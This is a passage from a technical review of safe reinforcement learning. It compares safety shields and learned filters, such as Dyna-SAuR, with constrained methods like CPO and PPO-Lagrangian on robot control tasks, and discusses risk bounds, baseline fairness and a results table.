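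Suppose the warehouse robot is 15 m from a wall, moving at 6 m/s, and is about to coast for half a second. That would leave 12 m, and it needs 9 m to stop, so it should have 3 m to spare. If the predicted stopping point is uncertain by 1 m, the shield allows the action. Early in training, when the uncertainty might be 4 m, the shield would block the same action. The shield therefore allows more actions as data reduces the uncertainty.

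By the union bound, the risk over a whole episode is at most the sum of the risks permitted at each step. With a permitted risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, an episode of 200 steps is safe with a probability of at least 98%. (The caption of the results table gives 1 in 100,000, but the bounds in the table match 1 in 10,000.) The warehouse robot would again need a limit of about 1 in 29 million per step.

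Checking such small risks by simulation would take more than 100 million samples per action. The shield instead uses a formula that assumes the predicted states follow a normal distribution, so smaller risks take no longer to check. But the result depends on the distribution's extreme tails, where a small error in shape can matter a great deal. On one obstacle task, Goodall's tests rejected the normal distribution at 13 of 21 prediction steps, although tests with 5,000 samples can detect quite small deviations.

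The baselines were given very different information. Model predictive shielding (MPS) and its extension DMPS had the exact equations, and Goodall removed all noise and disturbances from their environments. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had no information about the dynamics and a cost limit of 0.01. Goodall says that these differences make the comparison unfair in both directions. The new shield used more prior information than the word "unknown" suggests, because Goodall computed its backup controllers from a linear approximation of the simulator's own dynamics.

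The table gives the average reward and the share of safe runs at the end of training, for five of the ten tasks.

| Task | New shield | MPS | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole, target speed | 30.7; 100% | 43.2; 100% | 65.1; 100% | 152.0; 98.0% | 171.0; 81.1% |
| Drive a car out of a valley | 91.3; 100% | 85.1; 100% | 81.2; 100% | −30.4; 99.5% | 73.2; 88.4% |
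| Pass an obstacle | 22.9; 100% | −1.8; 100% | 20.2; 100% | 15.3; 93.9% | 34.2; 0% |
| Drive under a speed limit | 23.0; 100% | 22.7; 100% | 22.8; 100% | 22.9; 97.4% | 22.9; 0% |
| Hopper | 1,000; 100% | 1,000; 100% | 1,000; 100% | 1,005; 97.6% | 624; 0% |

PPO-Lagrangian failed to meet its own cost limit, at least with these settings, so a loose limit can't explain its results. If each violation has a cost of 1, a violation in every episode means an average cost of at least 1, which is 100 times the limit.

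On the pole task, CPO was safe in 98.0% of runs, the same level that the new shield's theorem guarantees there, and earned five times as much reward as the shield. This measured result just meets a requirement of a 98% chance of safety, and by that standard the shield looks far too cautious. But CPO fails a requirement of no violations at all, and it narrowly missed its own limit, which was stricter than 98%.

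On the hopper, the three shields earned exactly the reward for staying upright. The new shield's backup controller could recover from such a small set of states that the shield intervened at every step, and the learned policy never acted. The perfect safety record on this task is therefore due to the backup controller. Goodall checked the set of recoverable states with simulated runs, not with a proof.

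All these figures describe the end of training. The new shield had some violations early on, before its error margins were accurate.

### A filter trained inside a learned model

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for a backup controller. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, needs only a definition of failure and some initial data from the environment. It repeats these steps:

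1. Train a group of neural networks to predict the next state. Where the networks disagree, the model is uncertain.
2. Train a filter in simulated runs of this model. The filter must avoid failures as well as regions where the model is uncertain.
3. Train the task policy with the filter active, and collect new data from the real environment.
4. Retrain the model on all the data. The region of certainty grows, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

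The filter divides the possible actions with a plane and moves any action on the wrong side to the nearest permitted one. A vector u describes the plane. The vector's direction determines which actions to favour, and its length, between 0 and 1, how many to exclude. If the only action is an acceleration between −1 and 1, then u = −0.25 permits everything up to 0.5, while u = −0.75 requires braking at 0.5 or harder. Training penalises long vectors, so the filter learns to intervene as little as possible.

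Eisele and colleagues tested the method on a cart that must balance a pole while driving to a goal near the edge of its track, and on a walking robot with a 17-dimensional state. They compared it with PPO-Lagrangian, DH-RL (an earlier method that learns a filter by interacting with a simulator), and Infoprop-Dyna (which learns a similar model but has no safety mechanism). They trained each method ten times.

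The researchers tried to equalise the starting conditions. They gave Dyna-SAuR and Infoprop-Dyna the same initial data. PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL cannot use stored data directly, so the researchers let them practise for as many steps as that data contained before counting their failures. All four methods therefore had the same amount of experience, but the stored data came from separate controllers, while PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL had to learn from their own early attempts.

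During training, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than any other method, and none of its runs on the cart task had more than one failure. It earned the most reward of the three safe methods on the cart task and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on the walker task. Infoprop-Dyna, which is not one of the three safe methods, earned more than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks.

The comparison with Infoprop-Dyna is the most informative because both methods had the same initial data and a similar model, so the large difference in failures must come mainly from the filter and how it changes exploration. Eisele and colleagues also tested their method on the cart task with parts removed. Removing the penalty on long vectors lowered the reward but left the filter safe. Removing the extra practice from difficult and highly rewarded states increased failures.

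Counting training failures puts PPO-Lagrangian at a disadvantage, because its constraint limits the average cost of the policy it is learning, and it can learn what causes failures only by failing during training. The count is still the right measure for a robot that learns on the warehouse floor.

Dyna-SAuR has no formal guarantee for the real environment. Its filter is only as reliable as the model in the regions where the networks' predictions agree, and those predictions can agree and still be wrong.

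### What remains under equal conditions

None of these tests gives a filter and an expected-cost method the same requirement, knowledge and scoring. The small vehicle problem comes closest, but it includes no expected-cost method. As with the collision ban, a limit of 0 on expected violations allows all the safe policies and no others, so an exact solver using that limit would find the same best policy as the joint method with K = 20,000. The large differences in the other tests must therefore come mainly from how the algorithms learn and what information they have.

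The grid test of RECREG supports the same conclusion. RECREG's model-free mode was no safer than TRPO-Lag, and neither used the transition probabilities.
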